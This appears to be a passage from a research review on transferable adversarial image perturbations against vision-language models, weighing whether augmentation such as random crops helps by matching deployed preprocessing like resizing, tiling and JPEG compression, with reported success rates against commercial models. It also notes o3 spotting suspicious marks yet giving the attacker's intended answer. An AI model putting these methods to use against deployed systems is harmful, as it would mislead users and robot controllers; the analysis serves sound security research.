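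Claude 3.7's encoder does not necessarily use large patches. A system that halves the image's width and then uses 16-pixel patches also covers 32 original pixels with each patch, and could look much the same from outside. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) treats the preprocessing of deployed models as unknown to outsiders and distinguishes systems that resize every image to one fixed size from those that work at several resolutions.

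Success rates also combine the two steps of transfer. If a perturbation changes the encoder's output enough in 80% of cases, and the language model's answer changes with it in three-quarters of those, the attack succeeds 60% of the time. The rate would be the same if the encoder's output changed enough in 60% of cases and the answer always changed with it. Because the scoring compares descriptions, a model that mentions both the original subject and the inserted one may also score lower than a model that gives a short description, even if their encoders respond identically.

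Varying how long a model reasons comes closer to isolating the language model's role. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning evidently did not reverse the change in the image's apparent content, though a modest effect could be hard to detect with rates this close to 100%. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks in the image but still gave the answer the attacker intended.

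### Preprocessing as a rival explanation

Deployed systems may resize an image, cut it into tiles or compress it before the encoder receives it. Augmentation might help simply because it prepares the perturbation for this. Let $\pi$ be the target's preprocessing and $\ell'$ its loss. The target's gradient over the original pixels is then

$$J_\pi^\top\,\nabla \ell'(\pi(z)),$$

which has the same form as the gradient under a random transformation $T$. If $T$ resembles $\pi$, augmentation can improve gradient alignment even when the surrogate's gradient has no noise or private features to remove. Athalye and colleagues used random transformations for much the same purpose.

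Random crops fit this explanation especially well. A system that cuts large images into tiles gives its encoder crops, so a perturbation that works on many crops should work better on them than one that works only on the whole image. Resizing and tiling also change an image's geometry more than its colours, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that crops, rotations and shifts helped M-Attack while colour changes did not.

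*DRIFT* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, provides the clearest evidence that matching the preprocessing helps. With the model fixed, compressing the images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Including the compression while making the attack raised the success rate to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

Other tests change the preprocessing but not the attack. *MissClick* (2026) studied models that locate buttons and other items on a screen. Mild JPEG compression or blurring reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. Preprocessing can therefore destroy a perturbation that was not made to survive it.

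M-Attack-V2 was much less fragile. When Zhao and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75 before sending its images to older commercial models, success barely changed on GPT-4o (99% to 97%) and Claude 3.7 (67% to 68%), but fell from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. The attack's crops may have favoured coarser patterns that survive compression, even though they do not imitate it. That would support the idea that augmentation removes fragile detail, but the comparison with *MissClick* is loose because the attacks and tasks differ. AttackVLM, the version without crops, succeeded too rarely on these models to serve as a control.

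Preprocessing cannot be the whole explanation, because augmentation also helps when the target does little or no preprocessing. Inception v3 and Inception v4 take images of the same size, yet DI greatly improved transfer between them. Jiang and Chen's finding that DI harmed transfer from robust surrogates is even harder to explain by preprocessing. The targets' preprocessing was the same for standard and robust surrogates, so it should have favoured DI in both cases.

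It could still account for part of the benefit on deployed systems, and compression is the least relevant transformation for testing that. The literature seems to lack tests that vary resizing or tiling while keeping the model fixed. Researchers could run one directly on an open vision-language model by making images with and without source crops, then giving the model both sets, once as whole images and once as tiles. If crops help mainly by preparing the image for tiling, most of their advantage should disappear when the model receives whole images. If they help by making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, the advantage should remain with whole images but shrink when the target's encoder is the surrogate itself.
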